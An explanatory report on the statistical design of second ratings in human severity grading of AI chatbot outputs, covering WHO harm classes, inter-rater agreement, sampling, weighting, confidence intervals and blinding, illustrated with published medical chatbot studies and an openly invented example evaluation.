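# Checking human severity ratings in AI safety evaluations: second raters, agreement and confidence intervals

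## What a severity rating is and what a second rating can check

Researchers, hospitals and companies often test the safety of an AI system by collecting its outputs and having people judge them. A clinician or another trained reader gives each output a severity grade, which records on an ordered scale how bad the harm from it could be. The evaluators fix a threshold in advance, such as "severe", and count outputs graded at or above it as serious outcomes. The share of outputs that are serious outcomes is usually the headline result.

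A severity grade depends on both the text and the reader. Gwet observes in *Handbook of Inter-Rater Reliability* that two people who independently rate the same subjects may differ, sometimes substantially, partly because of attributes of the raters. The usual check is double-coding, in which two people independently grade the same items with the same written rubric and the evaluators compare the results.

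The practice comes from content analysis, in which researchers systematically sort texts into categories they can count. In *Content Analysis Introduction*, Franzosi traces the term to papers from 1942, one of which linked its growing use to the political scientist Harold Lasswell. The early material was political and included propaganda, newspaper editorials and May Day slogans. In *Language of Politics*, edited by Leites (1949), Abraham Kaplan and J. M. Goldsen wrote a chapter on the reliability of the categories, and I. L. Janis wrote another on validating content analysis. So the field already treated consistency between coders and the truth of their results as separate problems. In *Reliability of Content Analysis*, Scott (1955) addressed nominal scales, whose categories have no order.

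Severity scales are ordered. The ones used in medical AI evaluations come from patient safety, where staff grade the harm described in incident reports. England and Wales produce about 100,000 of these reports a month (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018, *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*). Health services can't investigate every report, so they need to classify severity consistently to decide which to look at first.

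### What the rater grades

An item is the unit that receives a grade, most often a single response. *A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) put 30 patients' questions to six language models in Polish and English, generated five answers each time, and had two dentists label all 2,700 answers. An item can also be smaller than a response, such as the single recommended next step graded in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote three to six poor but plausible next steps for each of 61 published hospital cases, 259 in all, of the sort an inexperienced doctor might propose. Clinicians graded the harm each step could do, and the researchers then measured how often models repeated the steps after seeing them.

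A rater may read a whole conversation and give it one grade. This suits harm that builds up over many turns, such as when a chatbot gradually starts to agree with a user's delusion but no single reply looks alarming. The rubric then needs to specify whether the grade depends on the worst turn or on the overall course of the conversation.

Rating larger items keeps the context but loses detail. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) audited five models on orthodontic questions and coded each response as a whole rather than each claim, so a response with one invented treatment protocol counts the same as one with several.

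A headline percentage may also count a different unit from the one the raters graded. Mysior and colleagues report that 56% of outputs from three models were harmful when the models had no safety instructions. The dentists labelled individual answers, but the 56% is the share of questions for which at least one dentist flagged at least one of the five answers. If 15% of answers were flagged, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, of questions would have at least one flagged answer. In practice, flags tend to cluster within questions, so the answer-level rate behind such a figure would be higher than 15%, but 56% would still greatly overstate the chance that any one answer is harmful.

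### Potential harm and the WHO classes

Hospital staff mostly grade harm that has happened, while raters in an AI evaluation usually have to grade potential harm. In the orthodontic audit, no clinician acted on an answer and no patient saw one, and the same is true of nearly every test that researchers run before deployment.

An example from the World Health Organization's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) shows the difference between actual and potential harm. Someone connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. If a colleague notices before the infusion starts, the incident is a near miss. If the blood is infused but happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies of the reaction, it is a harmful incident. A grade of actual harm would range from none to death across these cases,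 but a grade of potential harm would be the same in all three because it rates the mistake itself.

WHO distinguishes five degrees of harm:

| Grade | WHO's definition, condensed |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms, or none that anyone detected, and no need for treatment |
| Mild | Mild symptoms; loss of function or harm that is minimal, or intermediate but short-term; at most a minimal intervention, such as extra observation or minor treatment |
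| Moderate | Symptoms that require intervention, such as a further operation or additional treatment; a longer hospital stay; or permanent or long-term harm |
| Severe | Symptoms that require life-saving or other major treatment; a shorter life expectancy; or major permanent or long-term harm |
| Death | On the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term |

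The classes merge how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and how much treatment it calls for. WHO's drafters acknowledged that recording these separately would be desirable, but kept a single scale because people who assign a degree of harm already combine them. As a result, some classes are hard to tell apart. Permanent harm appears under both moderate and severe, and only the word "major" separates the two. Where evaluators set the threshold at severe, a good part of the headline share can depend on how a rater reads that word. Mild and moderate can also overlap in WHO's wording, since minor treatment (mild) is itself a kind of intervention (moderate). Lopez and colleagues gave their raters a tighter version in which moderate harm needs more than a minimal intervention.

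Cooper and colleagues examined 21 schemes for grading harm in primary care, including WHO's, and found that the boundaries between severity levels differed. Of the schemes written specifically for primary care, four classed a hospital admission as severe harm and two as moderate. Their own scheme grades hospital care by its length and intensity, so a few hours of observation in an emergency department is moderate harm and several weeks in a high-dependency unit is severe. They also found that WHO's severity classes cover only physical outcomes, although its general definition of harm includes suffering such as fear and grief. Only six of the 21 schemes included psychological harm, and only two allowed it to be rated moderate or severe. Evaluators of a mental-health chatbot who adopt the WHO classes unchanged therefore give their raters no criteria for much of the harm they are most likely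 to see.

Cooper and colleagues tell people who code incident reports to infer nothing that the report does not state, and to choose the least severe harm that is evident when the full extent is unclear. This is sensible for incidents, but raters of chatbot responses cannot do it because they are grading potential harm. Nothing has happened yet, so they have to infer who will read the response, whether that person will act on it, and whether a pharmacist or relative will step in. The rubric has to specify these conditions. It might tell raters to grade the worst outcome that could reasonably follow if an adult in average health took the advice without asking anyone else. Otherwise, one rater may grade the most likely outcome and another the worst conceivable one, and both will have applied the WHO definitions correctly.

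### Grades have an order but no fixed distances

The levels run in order from none through mild, moderate and severe to death, but the definitions don't make the step from none to mild equal to the step from severe to death. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal.

A mean of grades coded from 0 (none) to 4 (death) assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Suppose one system gives ten responses, of which nine are harmless and one could kill. Its mean is 0.4. A second system gives six harmless responses and four that could do mild harm, and its mean is also 0.4. Few people would call the two equally safe. The share of responses at or above a threshold doesn't require equal steps because it uses only the order of the grades, but it ignores differences between grades on the same side of the threshold. The order also matters when two raters disagree, since a split between none and severe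 is a bigger disagreement than one between moderate and severe. Some measures of agreement take the size of the gap into account.

### What a yes/no label gains and loses

Evaluators can avoid the question of spacing between severity levels by asking only whether an output is harmful. Mysior and colleagues defined a harmful answer as one with advice that could lead to physical injury, damage to the teeth, clinical deterioration or compromised safety. This included wrong doses, dangerous home treatments and failure to send a patient with a possibly life-threatening condition to urgent care. They chose not to grade severity because they considered any unsafe answer clinically unacceptable, whatever the size of the harm. The label was also meant for a filter that holds back suspect answers for human review, and they thought degrees of severity would add subjectivity without changing the decision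 to hold or release an answer.

The argument is sound for a filter. It is weaker when the label has to describe how dangerous a system is, because a yes/no label counts a whitening recipe that wears down enamel the same as a missed emergency. Lopez and colleagues found that one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5 repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful recommendations, 48.5% of the moderate ones, 37.7% of the severe ones and 25.9% of those that could cause death. The rate fell steadily as severity rose in 14 of the 21 model configurations. A yes/no label would have hidden this pattern by giving each model a single rate, determined mostly by whichever grade had the most items.

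The orthodontic audit also supports this. Of 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination (content that no source supports), but only 65 (13.0%) contained something that Allaf and Ozcan judged able to alter a treatment decision. Across the five models, rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the broad measure and from 10% to 16% on the narrow one. This sevenfold gap is not a reliable guide to other evaluations, because 45 of the 100 questions contained an invented device, protocol or reference as a trap, and Allaf and Ozcan drew the severity tiers themselves. When they tried other boundaries, the gap ranged from about twofold to nearly eightfold. The dentists' label, "could injure the patient", is also much narrower than "contains a hallucination", so it probably hides less variation in severity.

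A yes/no label does not guarantee agreement either. The same two dentists also marked the same answers yes or no for hallucination. They had a written guide and had held a calibration meeting. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when two raters agree on everything, was 0.722 for harm and only 0.387 for hallucination. Mysior and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an inherently subjective notion. Their design cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that one dentist sometimes overlooked a small error the other caught. Their definition covered any factual error, down to a misnumbered tooth, so the dentists could disagree in this way even if they meant the same thing by "hallucination".

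Rating severity on a scale of four or five grades has a practical advantage, because evaluators can later convert the grades to yes or no at any threshold. If they collect only yes-or-no ratings, they have to rate everything again to get grades.

### An invented evaluation

The running example is an invented data set. A company tests a health chatbot with 40 prompts and generates 10 responses to each, 400 in total. Each response is one item. A clinician, the first rater, grades the potential harm of each response as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe" includes responses that could lead to death. The company chose this grade as the threshold for a serious outcome before the grading began. The first rater marks 32 responses severe, so the headline rate would be 32/400, or 8%.

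The company then picks 100 of the 400 responses at random and gives them to a second clinician, who grades them with the same rubric without seeing the first grades. These 100 responses are the overlap sample, and the other 300 have one grade each. On average, the overlap sample will include eight of the 32 responses that the first rater called severe.

### How a rater can go wrong

The simplest fault is a slip, such as when the first rater misreads a dose, skips the last paragraph of a long response, or clicks "moderate" when she meant "severe". WHO defines a clinical error as the failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the application of an incorrect plan. A slip is the first kind of error, because the rater has the right idea of severity but fails to apply it to this response. Second ratings expose slips well because two people working separately seldom make the same one.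 The resulting disagreements have no common theme, and whoever slipped will usually see it on rereading. Second ratings can miss a slip that every rater is likely to make, such as overlooking a tenfold dosing error in an otherwise accurate table.

A rater may instead be attentive but apply a stricter or milder standard than the rubric intends. Suppose the first rater calls a response severe whenever it could put someone in hospital, and the second does so only when it could put someone in intensive care. They may rank all 100 responses in the same order and still report very different shares of severe responses, because they set the threshold at different points. The comparison of primary-care schemes shows that such differences are not limited to individual raters, since whole classification systems disagree about how severe a hospital admission is. In the overlap sample, the disagreement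 would run mostly in one direction, with the first rater calling severe nearly every response that the second does, as well as others that the second does not. Rereading the responses would not remove the disagreement, because each rater would give the same grades again. The second rating shows how far apart the two standards are, but it cannot show which is right. If both raters are stricter than the rubric intends by the same amount, their ratings will show no difference and the 8% will still be too high.

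The third possibility is that the raters have different ideas of what counts as harm. One counts only bodily injury, while the other also counts weeks of anxiety, a delay in seeking care, or loss of trust in a doctor. This is closer to WHO's "incorrect plan". Cooper and colleagues expect such judgements to vary with a coder's clinical role, knowledge and past experience. The totals may not reveal the difference, since two raters can each mark eight responses severe but choose largely different ones. But the disagreements cluster around certain subjects. In the invented evaluation, they might fall mostly on the responses to two or three prompts about bereavement or self-image, while the grades for medication questions match almost perfectly. Anyone checking the overlap sample should therefore read the disputed responses as well as count them.

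A calibration meeting before grading, like the one the two dentists held, is worth having because it narrows differences in the raters' standards and concepts. But if both raters learn the same mistake there, the second rating is less likely to reveal it.

### Why two raters can agree and both be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which independent raters applying the same rubric to the same items give the same grades. Validity is the degree to which the grades measure what they are meant to measure, in this case the harm the outputs could do. Double-coding measures reliability. In *Intercoder agreement with Atlas.ti*, Krippendorff describes a set-up in which someone writes coding instructions and coders independently apply them to the same material. He says that even perfect replicability gives the data only the potential to lead to valid answers.

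Two raters can easily agree on a severity rating that is wrong. Suppose a chatbot recommends two medicines that are dangerous in combination. Neither rater is a pharmacist or knows about the interaction, so both grade the response mild. A third rater with the same training would probably give the same rating.

In Allaf and Ozcan's audit, two coders checked 50 responses for invented devices, invented protocols and false attributions, and they agreed on all 50 in every category. This perfect agreement supports very little, for two reasons. The first, which the authors acknowledge, is that each category occurred only three to six times in the sample. The second is that the coders were checking categories, not severity. The authors had decided beforehand to put invented protocols in the most serious tier and untraceable citations in the least serious. Agreement that a response contains an invented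 protocol therefore doesn't show whether the response would harm a patient.

Agreement also depends on which items are rated. When the two dentists labelled 300 answers from pllum-12b, a small Polish model, their kappa rose from 0.722 to 0.98. Mysior and colleagues attribute the rise to the model rather than to the dentists, because most of its answers were harmful and this made agreement easy.

Checking the validity of two raters' grades requires comparing them with an outside standard. *Day 3*, a set of teaching slides on classical content analysis, distinguishes reproducibility, which two coders working independently can establish, from accuracy, which requires a standard that the researchers take to be correct. In a severity evaluation, that standard is usually an expert panel's reference grade. Allaf and Ozcan propose a test of this kind for their own tiers, in which clinicians would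 grade the severity of each response directly without knowing which model wrote it. Such a test could show that the tiers match clinical judgement, but the clinicians would still be estimating a harm that nobody had observed.

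## Choosing the raters and the outputs for a second rating

Some evaluations have no second rating. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 common health questions to four chatbots and had physicians grade the 888 answers, with one physician per answer. The physicians marked an answer unsafe if a patient or caregiver could cause harm by acting on it. The unsafe share ranged from 5.0% for Anthropic's Claude to 13.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the number of physicians as sixteen, a figure repeated in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), but the methods section and the list of contributions give fifteen.

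Draelos and colleagues had a fixed amount of physicians' time and chose to cover more questions instead of grading fewer questions twice. One physician graded all four chatbots' answers to a question, in random order and without knowing which chatbot wrote which. A strict physician was therefore strict with all four, which keeps the comparison between chatbots fair. But if the physicians were on the whole stricter than their colleagues would be, all four chatbots' rates of unsafe answers are too high, and nothing in the data would show it. This matters because Draelos and colleagues multiply the 5% rate by 43 million questions a month to reach more than two million unsafe answers. They also assigned questions by specialty, so a high rate on one topic could come from the topic or from the physician who graded it. They acknowledge this limit and did not compare topics.

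A small overlap sample would have required no extra readings. If the researchers had dropped 20 of the 222 questions, a second physician could have graded all 80 answers to another 20.

### Who gives the second rating

Using a second rater with the same training as the first tests whether another qualified person would apply the rubric in the same way. Using a specialist comes closer to testing whether the ratings are accurate, because she may recognise a harm that the first rater could not, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Evaluators should decide which of these they want to test before they recruit, since disagreement with a peer usually points to a mistake or an unclear rubric, while disagreement with a specialist may point to a gap in the first rater's knowledge.

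The choice of raters can greatly change the reported error rate. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about medicines. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator checked the same 70 chatbot answers and found factual errors in 45.7%, 32.9% and 55.7% of them respectively. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.486 for this judgement. The same evaluators agreed much more closely on whether the physician's or the chatbot's answer was better, with an alpha of 0.943. The error rates do not rise steadily with experience, and with only one verdict per answer at each level, the study cannot separate the effect of experience from the habits of particular evaluators.

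A second rater should also have no stake in the answer. People who write prompts to provoke failures may be too ready to see one. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025), 80 participants tried to draw inappropriate responses from models and categorised the results, then six medically trained reviewers reanalysed the prompts and responses. An organisation that runs a system may be too reluctant to see failures. OpenAI reports that Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, audited 100 outputs of an early version of its own decision aid, which uses an OpenAI model, and found none that were harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a trained panel of physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the tool's responses. At that rate, the chance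 of finding none in 100 is about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the version, the sample and the definition of harm may all have differed, so the difference can't be attributed to the raters alone.

Evaluators with too few clinicians may consider using a language model as the second rater. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* used a model to grade 6,291 answers to rheumatology questions. The model's judgements of whether the answers followed clinical guidelines agreed only weakly with those of physicians (0.38 on AC2, another measure that corrects for chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.53). With agreement that low, a model's grade cannot replace a second clinician's, although it may help identify responses that a clinician should read.

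### Training on practice items

Raters need practice with the rubric before their ratings count. In Agweyu's study, Penda advertised for physicians, received 162 applications and selected 30 people. They attended a half-day workshop, where they worked through example cases from outside the study sample, and then graded 30 practice records. Four of the authors had already graded these records independently and met to agree on a reference answer to each question.

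To pass, a rater could differ from the reference by one step on up to half of the answers, but never by two or more. The rule was stricter for questions about the risk of harm. A rater could confuse low with moderate, or severe with life-threatening, but could not confuse a lower grade with an upper one. This is a sensible rule for any evaluation whose main result is the share of answers rated above a threshold, because only errors that cross the threshold change that result.

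Agweyu and colleagues then left the 30 practice records and one routine follow-up visit out of the results, which reduced the 1,500 records to 1,469. Practice items have to be excluded because the raters review them against agreed answers. Their grades are then no longer independent, and counting them would make agreement look better than it is.

How evaluators choose practice items can also distort the result. Suppose the company in the running example takes 20 of its 400 responses for practice and deliberately includes eight that the first rater called severe. The remaining 380 contain 24 severe responses, so the rate drops from 8% to 6.3% before any second rating starts. Choosing practice items at random avoids this but gives raters little experience of the cases that matter most. In the Kenyan study, the panel found major safety concerns in 2.5% of responses. At that rate, a random set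 of 30 has a 47% chance of containing none. It is better to generate extra responses just for practice and pick plenty of severe and borderline ones from those.

Practice items should also show where sensible clinicians differ. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, found lower agreement on safety than on its other measures, with a Fleiss' kappa (a kappa for more than two raters) of 0.44 to 0.50. Its authors suggest that clinicians differ in their tolerance of risk and in how much cautionary wording or advice to see a doctor they expect. The evaluators also had no specific instructions to look for or penalise hallucinations. A training session can settle such matters in advance, such as what grade a correct answer should get if it leaves out when to seek urgent care.

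The people who write the reference answers set the standard for every other rater, so if they are lenient, the other raters will be too. In Kenya, one of the four physicians who wrote the reference answers was Penda's chief medical officer. It is wise to include people from outside the organisation that runs the system.

Raters who pass the test can still grade differently. All the Kenyan raters passed, yet one of them flagged 10 of the 37 responses rated as having major safety concerns. Each rater read two to four batches of 30 records, and at the overall rate of 2.5%, even 120 records would be expected to contain only three major concerns. This rater may have applied a stricter standard or received an unusually dangerous set of records. Evaluators can find out by having other raters grade the same batches, and they can do this while grading is still under way if they keep a running count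 of each rater's severe grades.

### Rating everything again, or a sample

If the set of outputs is small, every rater can grade every output. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots, and five clinical raters assessed the 252 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. This approach avoids every problem of sampling, but five ratings of each response in the running example would take 2,000 readings.

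Most evaluators therefore have to choose a subset. The table compares the options for the 400 invented responses, 32 of which the first rater rated severe.

| Design | Second ratings | First-rater severe grades checked | Can it find severe responses that the first rater missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 32 | Yes, all that the second rater recognises |
| Random overlap sample | 100 | About 8 | Yes; each one found stands for 4 in the full set |
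| Enriched sample: all 32 severe and 68 of the others | 100 | 32 | Yes; each one found stands for about 5.4 |
| Severe only | 32 | 32 | No |

### How much a random overlap sample can show

In a random overlap sample, every response has the same chance of selection, here one in four. The second ratings therefore describe the whole set without adjustment, and they can reveal first ratings that were too high as well as too low. The weakness is that the sample will probably contain few severe responses, because they are rare. The company expects eight but could easily get five or eleven by chance.

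Suppose the sample contains exactly eight outputs that the first rater graded severe, and the second clinician confirms five. The confirmation rate is 62.5%, but its 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method for small samples, runs from 31% to 86%. The second clinician might therefore reject anywhere from about one in seven to more than two-thirds of the first rater's severe grades. The company can't tell from this whether its 8% figure is roughly right or badly inflated.

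If the second clinician instead grades all 32 and confirms 20, the rate is again 62.5% but the interval narrows to between 45% and 77%. For those 32 responses, 62.5% is exact. The interval shows how far the rate might differ for other responses the chatbot could have given, and it is somewhat too narrow because the company generated ten responses to each prompt. For a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, the company would need around 90 severe responses. If 8% of responses are rated severe, it would have to generate more than 1,100 to get them.

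To plan a random overlap sample, evaluators can divide the number of severe items they want in it by the expected rate of severe items. If they want 30 and expect a rate of 8%, they need 375 items, which is nearly the whole invented data set. A fixed fraction, such as 10%, may contain almost no severe items. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* classed 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain as unsafe or potentially unsafe, but only six of them as major. A random third of all 300 answers would contain two major ones on average, and about one time in twelve it would contain none.

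In the Kenyan study, a second panel member graded a random 10% of the records, about 147 of the 1,469, without seeing the first scores. In the full set, the panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.5% to 9.3%) and rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The random 10% would therefore have included about 12 harmful responses, only three or four of them major. That is enough to notice if panel members were using the rubric in very different ways, but far too few to check the 2.5% rate for major concerns. Agweyu and colleagues calculated a Fleiss' kappa for unsafe advice but reported their agreement figures in a supplementary table, not alongside the 7.8%. The interval around the 7.8% accounts for the limited number of records but not for disagreement between raters.

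Lopez and colleagues had far more serious items to compare. A second clinician independently graded 114 of their 259 deliberately poor recommendations, or 44%. The two clinicians gave the same grade to 89 of the 114 (78.1%). Their agreement was as follows:

| Measure | Value | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.716 | 0.606 to 0.806 |
| Weighted kappa, linear weights | 0.805 | 0.723 to 0.871 |
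| Weighted kappa, quadratic weights | 0.881 | 0.810 to 0.931 |

The weighted values give partial credit for near misses. Since they are higher, most of the 25 disagreements were probably between neighbouring grades.

The percentages in the paper imply that the full set had 61 severe recommendations and 27 that could cause death, about a third of the total. A subset with the same mix would contain about 39 of these, compared with three or four major concerns in the Kenyan overlap sample. The Kenyan sample had fewer because its records came from ordinary clinic visits, while Lopez and colleagues wrote their recommendations to be poor. They fixed the subset in advance, which prevents evaluators from picking items that look easy to agree on. They do not say in the methods section whether they chose it at random. The other 145 recommendations have only one clinician's grade. Where the two clinicians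 differed, the researchers kept the more severe grade, so a second rating could raise a recommendation's final grade but not lower it.

### Enriched samples and their weights

When serious outcomes are rare, evaluators can over-represent them in the sample for second rating. With the same budget of 100 second ratings, the company could send the second clinician all 32 responses that the first rater called severe and 68 chosen at random from the other 368. It should shuffle the responses so that their order doesn't reveal how the first rater rated them.

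The results then need weights, because responses the first clinician rated severe make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Each group's weight is the number of responses in the group divided by the number that received a second rating. It is 32/32 = 1 for the severe group and 368/68, or about 5.4, for the rest. Suppose the second clinician confirms 20 of the 32 and also rates two of the 68 severe. The raw share is 22%, which greatly overstates how common severe responses are. The weighted estimate is 20 × 1 + 2 × 5.4, or about 31 severe responses in 400. That is 7.7%, close to the first clinician's 8%, although the two clinicians disagree about 14 of the 100 responses they both rated.

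Agreement figures need the same correction. For 14 of the 100 responses, the clinicians disagree on whether the response is severe, so their raw agreement is 86%. After weighting, they disagree on about 23 of 400 and agree on 94%. A paper that reports agreement from an enriched sample should therefore say whether the figure is weighted.

Enrichment gives a precise check on the first rater's severe grades but leaves the number of missed cases uncertain. Two out of 68 is 2.9%, with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 10.1%. Applied to 368 responses, this means 3 to 37 missed cases and an overall severe rate of about 6% to 14%. The company can reduce this uncertainty by dividing the 368 further. Missed cases are more likely among responses the first rater called moderate than among those she called harmless, so it makes sense to take more of the 68 from the moderate group and give each group its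 own weight. A language model's flags could help to form the groups, since they would affect only a response's chance of selection and not its grade. Every group still needs some second ratings, because weighting can't correct for a group that has none.

### Re-rating only the severe items

The 32 responses that the first rater called severe produce the headline result. If the second clinician checks only these, the severe count can fall or stay the same but can't rise, because the clinician sees no responses that could be added to the severe group.

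Let *c* be the share of the first rater's severe grades that the second clinician confirms, and *m* the share of the other 368 responses that she would call severe if she saw them. Her severe rate for the full set is then:

(32 × *c* + 368 × *m*) / 400

Re-rating the 32 severe responses shows that *c* is 62.5% but gives no information about *m*. If the company reports that 20 of 400 responses, or 5%, were severe, it is assuming that *m* is zero. The rate is 5.9% if *m* is 1%, 8% again if *m* is 3.3%, and 9.6% if *m* is 5%. Small values of *m* matter because *m* applies to 368 responses, while *c* applies to only 32.

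The count could fall from 32 to 20 even if both clinicians were equally careful and had the same standard, so the drop is not evidence that the first rater was too strict. Suppose each makes some mistakes and would call 32 of the 400 responses severe, with 20 in common. If the second clinician had gone first and the first had re-rated only the responses the second called severe, the count would also have fallen from 32 to 20.

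*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* shows how much a check can miss when second raters see only the outputs that the first rater flagged. Three physicians from the relevant specialty classified each of 100 ChatGPT answers as potentially harmful or not. Fifteen answers received one flag, one received two, and none received three. That makes 17 flags, so a single rating of all 100 answers would produce between five and six on average. If one physician in each specialty had rated first and the other two had reviewed only the flagged answers, the check would have missed about ten answers that at least one of the other two considered potentially harmful. It would also have hidden the physicians' disagreement, which was so great that their flags may reveal little about which answers were dangerous.

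After the Kenyan study, Agweyu and colleagues audited the 37 responses flagged as major concerns. They found that many reflected judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable treatment that the clinician had already entered. The audit helps explain these cases and suggests that some belonged in a lower grade. But it did not cover the 78 minor concerns or the 1,354 responses without a flag, so it can't show that the 2.5% rate of major concerns is too high overall. They describe the audit among the study's limitations and still report all 37 cases, which is right because the audit could only have reduced the number.

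Re-rating only the severe items is reasonable when evaluators want to confirm the examples they plan to publish or to establish a minimum number of severe responses. The company could say that two clinicians independently called 20 of the 400 responses severe. That count is correct, and the second clinician's total for all 400 would be at least 20.

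## Keeping the second rating blind

After the company in the running example draws its 100 responses, it has to prepare a file of them for the second clinician to grade. Her grades are an independent check only if she is blind to the first rating, meaning that neither the file nor her colleagues reveal how it went.

### What to hide from the second rater

The most obvious thing to hide from the second rater is the first rater's grade. People's judgements drift towards values they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinician hesitating between "moderate" and "severe" is more likely to choose "severe" if they can see that the first rater did. The two raters then agree more often than they would have independently, and the second is less likely to correct the first's mistakes.

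The first rater's comments can bias the second rating more than the grade does, because they supply a reason. A remark such as "dose too high for a child" draws the second clinician's attention to one sentence. She checks the dose, agrees, and may not notice that the response also fails to say when to call an ambulance. *Closing the Loop* (2023), which tested machine-written explanations as an aid for people labelling sponsored posts, warns that explanations may lead annotators to rely on the cues mentioned in them. Text highlighted by the first rater can have the same effect.

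Evaluators should also remove the name of the chatbot that wrote each response. A clinician may read an ambiguous sentence charitably when it comes from a company's chatbot they trust, and harshly when it comes from one with a poor reputation. Two raters with the same prejudice would agree with each other and still rank the chatbots wrongly. Chatbots sometimes name themselves in their replies, so evaluators have to search the text for names as well as delete the column that lists them.

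A rater who knows that 8% of responses have been graded severe so far, or that the company hopes to report less than 5%, may grade the next borderline response as less severe because she seems to be finding too many. Evaluators who count each rater's severe grades to spot an unusually strict rater should not show raters the counts.

The reason for an item's selection can reveal its first grade. A clinician who learns that a batch contains "the ones we were worried about" knows roughly how the first rater graded those responses. If the company sends her only the 32 severe responses, she will probably guess their grades without being told. An enriched sample is easier to disguise, but she may still notice that it contains many dangerous responses. It helps to tell raters beforehand that the proportion of severe responses in the file is not evidence of how common they are overall. Item numbers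 and file names should also be random.

### What happens when raters see earlier judgements

The largest comparison comes from breast-cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed 1,119,191 women from 43 centres. When the first reader chose recall, the second reader was more likely to agree if that decision was visible. The odds of recall were about 8% lower when the second reader was blinded (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986), with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The comparison was observational, so the blinded readings may have differed in other ways. When a second reader follows the first, the case skips the arbitration that a disagreement would have triggered.

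*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women and found more cancers. Seeing the first decision could shift recalls either way, because a reader can follow an all-clear as easily as a recall. Evaluators therefore can't predict whether seeing the first grade will lead second raters to give more or fewer severe grades, but they can expect it to raise agreement. Reporting systems in the UK also let the second reader look up the first reader's decision. A severity check is safer if the software withholds the first grade until the second rater has submitted hers.

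Experiments on language annotation show how a visible first answer can make its source look more accurate. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five trained students worked on the grammar of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another reviewed it, while two more each corrected the output of a different automatic parser. The two parsers scored 82.3% and 82.1% when measured against the human analyses, but 89.2% and 87.9% when measured against the corrected versions of their own output. The remaining student compared the versions without knowing their sources and preferred the human one in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of label. A second clinician who edits the first clinician's grades is in the same position as the students who corrected the parsers' output.

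Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, asked professional translators to mark errors in German translations. Some started from a clean text and others from errors that GPT-4 had already marked. The correlation between two annotators' scores, calculated from their marks, was 0.327 without the AI's marks and 0.671 with them. Zouhar and colleagues attribute this rise to the pre-filled marks. Annotators also gave each translation an overall score, and the correlation between those scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7 out of 100, so the AI's marks changed the result as well as the agreement, though the lower scores matched an earlier expert evaluation more closely.

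A model's suggestions can influence even expert annotators. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), experts who saw a model's suggestions agreed with its predictions more than experts who did not. However, the annotators in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions.

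The best case for showing earlier judgements comes from *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators edited error marks made by themselves, a colleague or an AI system, without knowing which. For every 100 errors already marked, they marked another 55 to 59 when editing a colleague's work and 30 to 41 when editing their own. Annotations from separate groups of translators agreed better after this second stage, which the researchers take as a sign of higher quality. But when the researchers planted false error marks in one document for each language pair, translators left an average of 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and one translator kept 78.8%.

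Showing a rater the earlier judgement can therefore produce better final grades, but the second rating then no longer tests the first. The company can get better final grades and still test the first rating if the second clinician grades blind, the software stores her grades, and the two clinicians see each other's work only when they resolve their disagreements.

### Regrading, searching again and recounting

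In this report, "blind re-derivation" means rebuilding a result from the underlying material without seeing the first version. Evaluators can do this at three depths, and they find different errors at each.

| What the second person does | What she works from | What she can catch | What she will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrades findings | Harms the first rater identified, without their grades | Slips in the severity grade, a stricter or milder standard, claims that are not harms at all | Harms the first rater overlooked |
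| Searches again | The full output, the prompt and the rubric | All of the above, and overlooked harms | Harms that both raters overlook or misjudge, and counting errors |
| Recomputes the share | Raw grades, the list of items and the definition of the count | Duplicates, wrong denominators, a wrong threshold, practice items left in | Any wrong grade |

In the running example, the second clinician reads each whole response and receives no list of harms, so she repeats the search for harms. If the company had sent her only a passage that the first rater had extracted from each response, she would just be regrading.

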